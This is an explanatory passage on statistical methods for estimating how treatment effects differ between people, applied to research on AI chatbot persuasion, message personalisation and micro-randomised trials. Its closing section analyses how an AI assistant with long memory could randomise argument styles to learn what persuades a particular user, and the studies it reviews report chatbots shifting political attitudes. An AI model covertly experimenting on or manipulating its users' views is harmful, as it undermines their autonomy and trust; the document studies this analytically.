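The simplest way to estimate a conditional average effect is to subtract the control group's mean from the treatment group's mean within each kind of person. This works well for two or three kinds. But ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 kinds, so an experiment with 10,000 people would have about ten people of each kind, five who had the conversation and five who didn't. Even after adjusting for starting attitudes, each kind's estimate would have a standard error of about 8.5 points. If the true effect were 8 points for everybody, about 180 kinds would appear to move away from the policy, and the most extreme estimates would be around −20 and +36.

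A *causal forest*, a method that Stefan Wager and Susan Athey published in 2018, uses the data to choose how to group people. A program picks the yes-or-no question about a recorded trait, such as whether someone is over 50, that divides people into two groups whose estimated effects differ most. It then divides each group again until the groups are small. Some of the differences it finds will be due to chance, and estimating the effects from the same people would make those differences look real. The program therefore uses half of the people to choose the questions and the other half to estimate the effects. The resulting series of questions is called a tree. Because a single tree is erratic, the program grows thousands of them on different random parts of the data. Ana's estimate is the average, over all the trees, of the effect in the small group she falls into.

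Other methods begin by predicting attitudes instead of effects. One that Edward Kennedy analysed in 2020 has four steps.

1. The researcher sets aside a fifth of the participants and trains two models on the rest. One predicts the final attitudes of people who had the conversation from their recorded traits, and the other does the same for the control group.
2. For each person set aside, the models predict an attitude with the conversation, *m*₁, and an attitude without it, *m*₀.
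3. The researcher corrects the difference between the two predictions using the attitude that the person actually reported. If a coin flip decided who had the conversation, the corrected score is

$$\varphi_i=\begin{cases}m_1-m_0+2\,(Y_i-m_1) & \text{with the conversation}\\ m_1-m_0-2\,(Y_i-m_0) & \text{without it}\end{cases}$$

4. After doing this for every fifth in turn, the researcher trains a final model to predict the scores from people's traits. Its prediction for a kind of person is the estimated conditional average effect.

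Chloe had the conversation and reported 74. If the models predict 66 for her with the conversation and 60 without it, her score is 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. Ben had the control chat and reported 30. If the models predict 45 for him with the conversation and 38 without it, his score is 7 + 2 × 8 = 23. Their true individual effects are 4 and 0, so neither score is a useful estimate of that person's effect.

Averaged over many people of one kind, however, the scores give that kind's average effect even if the predictions are wrong. Suppose *m*₁ is 5 points too high for some kind of person, which adds 5 points to each such person's predicted difference. It also lowers the doubled correction by 10 points for the half who had the conversation. That takes 5 points off the average for the whole group and cancels the error. If both predictions were zero, the score would be the transformed outcome from our coin-flip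 example. The models therefore serve to reduce noise, as the baseline did in training.

### Checking estimates against averages

Researchers cannot check a person's predicted effect against the true effect, as they could check a predicted house price against the sale price, because there is no record of the true effect. They instead test whether the predictions put people in the right order. They train the model on some participants and use it to predict the effect for others, who were also randomly assigned to the conversation or the control chat. They then sort these others into fifths by predicted effect and, within each fifth, subtract the control group's mean from the conversation group's mean.

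The table shows what they would find in our example, where the true conditional average effects have a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 3.8.

| Fifth of people, by predicted effect | Perfect predictions | Predictions that correlate at 0.5 with the truth | Useless predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8 |
| Second | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8 |
| Middle | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Fourth | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8 |
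| Highest | 13.3 | 10.7 | 8 |

With 2,000 new people, the gap between the highest and lowest fifths would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. That is precise enough to distinguish the middling predictions, which have a gap of 5.3 points, from useless ones.

A model can pass this test without revealing much about any one person. Under our assumed numbers, even if the predictions were perfect, 12% of people in the highest fifth would move away from the policy, and 59% of those in the lowest fifth would move towards it. The researchers would see only the averages for the two groups, 13.3 and 2.7.

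### Why does a subgroup difference take 16 times the people?

Suppose a conversation moves men by 10 points and women by 6. The average effect is 8 points, and the difference between the two groups, which statisticians call an *interaction*, is 4. Let σ be the standard deviation of attitudes after adjusting for where people started, and let half of the *n* participants have the conversation. The standard error of the average effect is

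$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

The effect among men is estimated from half as many people as the average effect, so its variance is twice as large, and the same is true for women. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the average effect and twice the standard error, 4σ/√*n*. The difference is also half the size of the average effect, so it is four times smaller relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so it takes 16 times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely relative to its size. With σ at 13.4 points, 45 people are enough to make the average effect twice its standard error, and about 720 are needed to do the same for the difference between men and women.

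*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) considers a study with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect, where the interaction, or the difference in effect between two groups, is half as large as the main effect. About 108 of 1,000 such studies would find a statistically significant interaction, and about four of those would get its direction wrong. The significant results would also overstate the interaction by a factor of about 3.5 on average, so a true 4-point difference between the effects on men and women would look like 14 points.

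The figure of 16 holds only if the interaction is half the size of the main effect, which Gelman's follow-up explanation (2023) presents as a reasonable supposition. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* bases the required sample on whether the effect reverses, disappears or shrinks in the other group. If the conversation moved men 8 points towards the policy and women 8 points away, 45 people would be enough to make the difference twice its standard error. An experiment big enough to measure a typical average effect would therefore easily detect a split this large, but could well miss a modest one.

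### A range for one person's effect

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, estimate each person's own effect as a range rather than a single number. They construct the ranges so that at least a chosen share, such as 90%, contain the true effect.

Ana's answer of 62 is known, so the researcher needs a range only for her missing Y(0). The researcher splits the control group in two and uses one half to train a model to predict the range that would contain 90% of answers from people with given traits. Because the model may be poor, the researcher tests it on the other half, measuring how far each answer falls inside or outside its predicted range. The researcher then widens or narrows all the ranges until they contain about 90% of those answers. If the adjusted range for people like Ana is 29 to 73, subtracting it from 62 gives a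 range of −11 to +33 for her individual effect.

That range reflects the uncertainty accurately, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot persuaded Ana. Its width comes from how much people like her differ from one another, so a larger control group would make the estimates of its ends more precise but wouldn't narrow it much.

In a randomised experiment where everyone receives the condition they were assigned, the guarantee holds however bad the model is, provided that participants are independent draws from the same population and nobody's treatment affects anyone else's outcome. Without random assignment, researchers must also assume that they have recorded everything that influenced both who was treated and how they responded, and they must accurately estimate either the chance of treatment or the spread of outcomes.

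The 90% is an average over everybody. If four-fifths of the population had settled views, the ranges could contain the truth for 95% of them and 70% of everyone else. Lei and Candès acknowledge that no method can guarantee useful ranges for every kind of person without further assumptions. The guarantee also doesn't cover people selected by their answers. Someone who reports 74 after a conversation would probably have reported a high number without it too, so if a trainer kept only the highest answers, the ranges would miss the truth more often and tend to overstate the chatbot's effect.

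For someone outside the experiment, both answers are missing. We can estimate a 95% range for each answer and subtract every value in one range from every value in the other. With predictions of 59 and 51 and the same noise as before, the individual effect would lie between −45 and +61. This range is so wide because it has to hold however the two answers are related. Wu and Wang note that such ranges are often too wide to be informative, and that assuming a positive correlation between the two answers can narrow them. A positive correlation is plausible for attitudes, but no experiment can confirm it.

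### Do groups move in parallel?

Persuasion researchers have mostly found that different kinds of people change their views in the same direction. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) argues from 23 survey experiments that people shift their views a little towards the information they receive, whatever their politics, age or education.

Coppock and two colleagues ran an experiment with 860 people from an online labour market and 518 policy professionals. Some participants read a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, argued for a flat tax, which taxes all income at a single rate. The researchers measured support for the policy on a scale from 1 to 7.

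| | Effect on Republicans (standard error) | Effect on Democrats (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.54 (0.15) |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.20) |

The article moved all four groups towards the flat tax, although Republicans and Democrats who hadn't read it differed by more than a point among the online workers and by about two and a half points among the professionals. But the online Republicans moved about twice as far as the online Democrats, and that difference is more than twice its standard error. Coppock accepts that effects are not exactly equal but regards most such differences as too small to matter politically. He defends more firmly the claim that there is no *backlash*, meaning that information doesn't move one group towards a position and another away from it.

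None of Coppock's experiments found backlash. He also cites a book by Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood that tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and found no case of it. Other researchers have reported backlash, and Coppock thinks it has probably happened sometimes, but he attributes much of the evidence to weak research designs. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students mixed evidence about the death penalty and concluded that both sides had become more extreme. But they had asked the students to judge how their own views had changed, which people often do badly. Coppock suggests that observers also confuse disliking a message with resisting it, even though people can dislike an argument and still move towards it.

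He makes an exception for *group cues*, messages about who supports a policy. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. A chatbot that mentions a party's position could therefore move Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions.

The evidence against backlash is about group averages, so it does not rule out our assumed population, in which the chatbot moves a quarter of people away from the policy.

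### Who moves furthest?

People who start out opposed to a position seem to move furthest when a chatbot argues for it. To estimate how persuasive AI could be, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on their 2025 experiments to predict the average attitude change for each combination of chatbot, training method, instructions and personalisation. They used it to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, without giving it the outcomes of the conversations it was ranking. This is similar to the check described above, but with conversations instead of people.

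| | Average effect, everyone | Average effect, people who initially disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All persuasive conversations | 9.4 points | 15.2 points |
| The 500 predicted to be most persuasive | 15.9 points | 26.5 points (later revised to 26.1) |

Regression to the mean shouldn't explain the gap between the columns, because people in the control group who initially disagreed would drift upwards too. The gap is also large. If half of the participants initially disagreed, the other half must have moved by only 3.6 points in the average conversation. That fits Coppock's claim about direction better than his claim that groups move by similar amounts.

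Much of the gap could arise because people who start lower on the scale can rise further. Someone who starts at 25 can rise by 75 points, compared with only 10 for someone who starts at 90. Suppose participants started at 54 on average, and those who disagreed started at 25. If every listener moved a fifth of the way to 100, the average effects would be 9.2 points for everyone and 15 for those who disagreed. If every listener moved 35% of the way, the effects would be 16.1 and 26.3. Both pairs are very close to the published figures, although the starting attitudes are invented and the rule treats every listener alike.

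This doesn't show that the rule is right. Coppock distinguishes a person's underlying attitude from the answer they give on a scale, and points out that equal changes in attitude can produce unequal changes in the answer. Suppose the scale compresses attitudes at both ends, so that the same change in attitude moves one person's answer from 25 to 40, another's from 75 to 86, and another's from 90 to 95. Someone who started at 10 would then gain only 8 points, whereas under the rule they would cover a fifth of the distance to 100 and gain 18. Comparing people who started at 10 with people who started at 25 would help to separate these explanations. Asking listeners what they already knew would also help, since people who disagree may simply have heard fewer of the arguments on the other side.

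A model that had learned only where people started could therefore pass the ranking test in any experiment that used the same scale.

The topic can matter as much as the listener. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment before the 2024 American presidential election in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. When the same researchers had a chatbot argue for a ballot measure that divided the parties less, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*.

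A chatbot's persuasiveness also depends on what listeners believe about it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Each person discussed that view with ChatGPT over three rounds. Beforehand, some read information about the chatbot's politics and others saw a blank screen. The chatbot was less persuasive when people perceived it as biased.

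The researchers randomly assigned what people read beforehand, so they could attribute the difference to that information. A comparison between people who already distrust chatbots and people who already trust them would be harder to interpret, because the groups also differ in age, politics and much else. The conditional average effects for these groups could accurately predict who will be persuaded less, but they wouldn't show that gaining a distrustful person's trust would make that person easier to persuade.

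## How much can a persuader gain by learning to personalise?

Personalising helps only when different kinds of people respond best to different messages. If one message works best on everybody, a campaign should send it to everybody, even if it moves some people much more than others. Knowing which people move furthest therefore doesn't tell the campaign what to say to each of them.

### Only differences between messages count

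Let *V*ₘ(*x*) be the average attitude that people with characteristics *x* would report after message *m* in a randomised experiment. The gain from personalising is

$$\text{gain}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_m V_m(X)\Big]-\max_m \mathbb{E}\big[V_m(X)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the average attitude if everyone receives the message that works best for their kind of person. The right-hand term is the average if everyone receives the single message that works best overall. Y(0) cancels, as it did in training, so a campaign can calculate the gain without a control group.

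The table shows three invented populations, each split equally between two groups. The numbers are average effects in points.

| Group 1: message A, message B | Group 2: message A, message B | Best single message | Best message for each group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6 | 6, 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 8.5, 7.5 | 7.5, 8.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 15, 13 | 3, 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The population in the bottom row has the largest differences between groups, but personalising gains nothing because message A is better for both. The same could be true of chatbots, which have a much larger effect on people who initially disagree than on others. That difference might help a campaign decide whom to contact, but it doesn't show that the two groups need different arguments.

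When one message is much better on average, personalising gains little, even if some people respond better to another. Suppose the difference between two messages follows a bell curve across kinds of people, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the messages work equally well on average, choosing the better one for each kind gains 0.8 points. If one is 2 points better on average, the gain falls to 0.17, because the other works better for only 16% of people. These gains would be the same whether the messages moved people by 3 points or by 30, so a chatbot can be very persuasive and still gain almost nothing from personalising. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) notes that research consistently finds the effects of political advertisements to be small and uniform, so personalising them seems to offer little gain.

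The formula covers only the traits that researchers record. A persuader that knew everyone's potential outcomes could gain more, but no experiment can determine how much. Suppose half of all people would support a policy after message A and half would support it after message B. Choosing the best message for each person gains nothing if the two groups are the same people, but raises support to 100% if the groups do not overlap. Recorded traits can narrow this range. If A wins the support of 60% of women and 40% of men, and B does the reverse, choosing by sex alone raises support from 50% to 60%, so perfect choices must gain at least 10 percentage points.

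### Gains that are only luck

A campaign has to estimate which message works best for each kind of person, and picking the highest of several noisy estimates makes personalising look better than it is. Suppose five messages each move every kind of person by exactly 8 points, so personalising gains nothing. The campaign tests them on 16 kinds of people, with 100 people for each combination of message and kind, or 8,000 in all. If attitudes vary by 13.4 points after adjustment, as in our earlier example, the average for each combination has a standard error of 1.3 points. Some message will look best for each kind by luck, and sending each kind that message will seem to gain about 1.2 points over sending everyone the message that tested best overall.

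A hundred times as many people would reduce this false gain to about 0.1 points. Personalising with too few people can also make a campaign less persuasive. Suppose there are two messages, and one is 1 point better for everybody. With 100 people per message for each kind of person, the campaign would choose the worse message for about 30% of kinds. It would lose an average of 0.3 points compared with sending everybody the better message.

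To avoid counting luck as a gain, researchers can choose the messages using one set of people and measure the gain on another. Ben Tappin and colleagues did this in 2022, in an experiment described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first phase, over 23,000 people read basic information about a policy, either a citizenship bill or a universal basic income, and some also watched one of many video advertisements for it. A model learned from the results which advertisement suited which people. In the second phase, over 5,000 other people each saw the best single advertisement, a random one, one the model chose for them, or only the basic information.

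Choosing advertisements by one trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Adding more traits, up to four, brought no further benefit. When data is limited, each extra trait leaves fewer people of each kind to learn from, so mistakes in choosing advertisements could cancel a small improvement. Extra traits could never reduce the gain if data were unlimited, because a campaign could ignore them.

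The 70% gain is relative to the effect of the best single advertisement. If that advertisement raised support by 2 points, the gain would be 1.4 points. The gain varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

### Half a point from personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments tested three ways of personalising a chatbot's conversations. The first put the listener's starting attitude and written reasons for it into the chatbot's instructions. The second trained chatbots to imitate conversations that included this information and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI. The third gave all of this information to the reward model that chose the chatbot's replies.

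Personal data increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), which is less than a twentieth of the 9.4-point average effect. No method of personalising added more than 1 point in any study. Telling the chatbot to argue with facts and evidence, whoever the listener was, added about five times the average gain from personal data.

The chatbots without personal data could still respond to whatever the listener typed. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having information in advance, which may be only part of the benefit of adapting to a person. Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. Some of that advantage may come from answering a listener's objections. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people also had more time to hear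 arguments.

### When tailoring makes a message worse

The formula can't give a negative gain, because a persuader that knows which messages work best can always send everyone the same one. A persuader that guesses what will appeal to each person can do worse than if it sent everyone the same message. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote a message of about 200 words for each of several thousand Americans. Some messages used no personal data, some used between one and nine of the reader's traits, and some used the wrong traits. In all, 8,587 people reported their attitudes, including a control group that read no message.

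| Issue | Effect of an untailored message | Effect when tailored to the reader | Effect when tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

Messages tailored to the reader did worse than untailored ones on three of the four issues. Messages based on nine traits were no more persuasive than those based on one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may have little to do with the reader's traits. GPT-4 may also misjudge what a group believes, or stereotype its members. It had no earlier results showing which messages worked on whom, unlike the model in the advertising experiment.

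The overall difference of 1.4 points could easily be chance (p = 0.23). That p-value implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8, so the result is compatible with the 0.43-point gain found in conversations. Similarly, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but found no evidence that tailored messages worked better than a single generic one. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their experiment doesn't show that personalising cannot work, and expect other experiments to find an advantage.

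### Compared with what?

In the table above, a message tailored to the reader does 1.4 points worse than an untailored message but 1.7 points better than one tailored to the wrong traits. Only the first comparison matters to a campaign deciding whether to personalise, since it would never choose to tailor messages to the wrong traits.

The choice of comparison also changes how large a positive result appears. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes four studies of political advertisements matched to people's personalities. A simulation based on the results predicted that moving from a typical match to a perfect one would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000, while moving from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more.

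*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure of 81.2% that is easy to misread for the same reason. The researchers recruited 900 people for ten-minute debates against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds of a participant ending closer to the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

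| Opponent | Change in the odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. Comparing the two GPT-4 rows isolates the effect of the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, an increase of about 49% in the odds. If the chance of ending at or above some level of agreement were 50% without personal data, it would be about 60% with it.

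The article originally described this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) attributes that to a calculation error and gives the correct p-value as 0.07. The 95% interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have made no difference or may have more than doubled the odds. Dalmiere and colleagues used the 81.2% as the expected effect of personalisation when deciding how many people to recruit. Their own experiment couldn't measure that effect, because all of its models wrote personalised texts.

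The interval is wide mostly because only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. On a 100-point scale with the noise in our example, the difference between two groups of 150 has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A true gain of 0.43 points would be statistically significant only if the experiment measured it as about 3 points or more. An experiment would need about 15,500 people for the true gain to be twice the standard error. Small experiments can therefore miss the gain, and those that find a significant one will tend to overestimate it.

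### Ratings, donations and heartbeats

Studies also disagree because they measure different things. The personality-matching studies asked people to rate how persuasive an advertisement was on a 5-point scale. People can rate an advertisement as more persuasive because its style suits them, without changing their view of the policy.

Donations are harder to give out of politeness. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six charity appeals and let them divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. The appeals were generic, tailored to the reader or tailored to a different kind of person. Appeals tailored to the reader received more money in one experiment, with 642 people, and those tailored to a different kind of person received less in the other, with 658. But because the six appeals competed for the same ten cents, a tailored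 appeal could take money from the other charities without increasing the total. The advantage might therefore be smaller for a charity whose appeal people read on its own.

Personal data can also include signals that people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people talk to a chatbot through a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations on different topics, and the chatbot received these measurements in two of them. People learned only halfway through that the chatbot could receive their measurements.

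During that first half, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale when it had the measurements. Over all four conversations, their attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards its position, which is 9.5% of the scale's length and about twenty times the gain from personal data in the 2025 experiments. The study had only 24 people, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 1% to 18% of the scale.

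It is also unclear whether the measurements caused the difference. When the chatbot received them, it was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It then asked fewer questions, which might have made it more persuasive whatever the measurements showed. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with somebody else's measurements would help separate the two explanations.

After people learned about the sensing, the difference in rated persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points. They always learned about it halfway through, after two conversations, so those earlier conversations could explain the fall. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of advertisements tailored to people's personalities.

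### Many occasions, one person

So far, personalising has meant learning from other people who share someone's traits. A program that deals with the same person every day could also learn from that person's own responses. Health researchers do this with *micro-randomised trials*, in which an app repeatedly chooses at random what to do for the same person.

HeartSteps, for example, is an app that encourages people with high blood pressure to walk more. Five times a day, it chose at random whether to send a suggestion, and a wristband counted the person's steps over the next half hour. Over 90 days there were up to 450 occasions per person, though the app skipped some, such as when the person seemed to be driving. Because the app chose at random, we can estimate the average effect of a suggestion across one person's occasions, just as random assignment lets us estimate an average effect across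 a group of people.

Suggestions can have lasting effects. Suppose each one adds 100 steps straight away but annoys the person, who then takes 30 fewer steps on the next occasion. If the app flips a fresh coin each time, occasions with and without a suggestion are equally likely to come right after another suggestion. The annoyance therefore lowers both averages equally, and the comparison correctly gives an immediate effect of 100 steps. In a crossover trial, this carryover would have biased the result.

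But the suggestion's total effect is only 70 steps, and looking only at the half hour after each occasion misses the other 30. To estimate the total, researchers also have to measure later outcomes and make an assumption about how long effects last. Past suggestions can also change how well a new one works, in which case the estimate applies only to someone who has been receiving suggestions about as often as the person in the trial.

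HeartSteps tried to allow for this with a running count of recent suggestions, called the dosage. The count shrank by 5% between occasions, so a suggestion counted for half as much after about three days. If another suggestion was predicted to do harm later, its immediate benefit had to be larger for the app to favour sending it. This rule assumes that the effects of old suggestions fade in roughly that way, but the effect of an argument that permanently changes someone's mind would not fade.

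### Could the tailoring be chance?

After the first week, HeartSteps used reinforcement learning to adjust each person's chance of being sent a suggestion. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked whether it had learned what worked for each of them. For 18 of the 63 people with enough usable data, the algorithm's forecasts favoured the same choice at least 90% of the time. This consistency may not reflect learning, because each forecast uses nearly all the same data as the one before it, so chance results early on can affect the forecasts for weeks.

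To see how often luck alone would produce this pattern, Ghosh and colleagues fitted a model to each person's step counts and changed it so that suggestions had no effect. They reran the algorithm 500 times with new random choices. In about 20% of the reruns, the number of people with such consistent forecasts was at least as extreme as 18, so chance could easily explain the total.

The direction of the forecasts was more informative. The algorithm favoured sending suggestions for 17 of the 18 people, more than in any rerun. When Ghosh and colleagues compared each person's result with reruns for that person, chance was an unlikely explanation for 13 of the 18.

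They also tested whether the algorithm had learned when to send suggestions. For 39 of 60 people, more than in any rerun, its forecasts consistently depended on whether the person's recent step counts at that time of day had been unusually variable. For only 4 of 43 people, fewer than in the reruns, the forecasts consistently depended on how much the person used the app, so there was no evidence that information about app use helped.

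Ghosh and colleagues say an algorithm personalises if it learns which choice works better for someone and keeps making it. By the formula at the start of this section, that may bring no gain over treating everyone alike. If suggestions help nearly everybody, an app could send them to everybody. Most of the 39 people also seemed to benefit more when their step counts had been less variable, so one rule might have served them all. To show a gain from learning about each person separately, researchers would have to compare the algorithm with the best single rule for everyone.

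The reruns also used a model in which a suggestion's effect in a given situation stayed the same for 90 days. They varied the algorithm's random choices but reused the unexplained variation in each person's recorded steps, so they test whether the algorithm's randomness could explain the pattern, but not every way the pattern could have arisen by chance.

### What could an assistant learn about one user?

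An AI assistant with a long memory could collect a similar record by discussing a different policy with Ana every day, as in the earlier design with twenty policies. Each time, it could choose at random between arguing from statistics and arguing from stories. The difference between her average final ratings after each style, adjusted for her starting ratings, would estimate how much more one style moves her on average than the other.

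We assumed earlier that Ana's adjusted ratings vary by 12 points from policy to policy. The assistant would then need 144 policies for a 4-point difference between the styles to be twice its standard error. For a 1-point difference, it would need 2,304 policies, or more than six years of daily conversations. The assistant could therefore learn fairly quickly about Ana only if there were a lot to gain. These two differences are the ones between messages in the top two rows of the first table.

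A persuader could learn faster by starting from what works on other people. HeartSteps similarly used a pilot study to set its initial forecasts, then updated them separately for each person. Suppose the difference between the two styles varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 2 points. After 50 policies, the best estimate for Ana would give about a quarter of the weight to her own record and three-quarters to the average for other people. Her record would count for more as it grew, provided she didn't change.

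Ordinary conversations would give the assistant much less data. People rarely rate their attitudes before and after a chat, and as the eight-week experiment showed, few of their chats touch on any one policy. An assistant could instead record whether Ana thanks it or asks another question, but it would then learn which style prompts those responses. It would also have to keep choosing at random, because if it settled on statistics after a good first week, it might never learn that stories work better. HeartSteps kept the chance of sending a suggestion between 20% and 80%, so it could always compare the two choices.

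Even a perfect record of this kind wouldn't show how much the assistant had changed Ana's views overall. If months of conversations made her trust markets more, that change would affect her answers both on days with statistics and on days with stories, so it would cancel out when the assistant compared the two. Estimating the overall change would require a control group of people who didn't use the assistant, and would give only an average across people.

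Ana's record could show that she tends to respond to statistics, but the assistant would have to learn from other people which statistics about housing work best.
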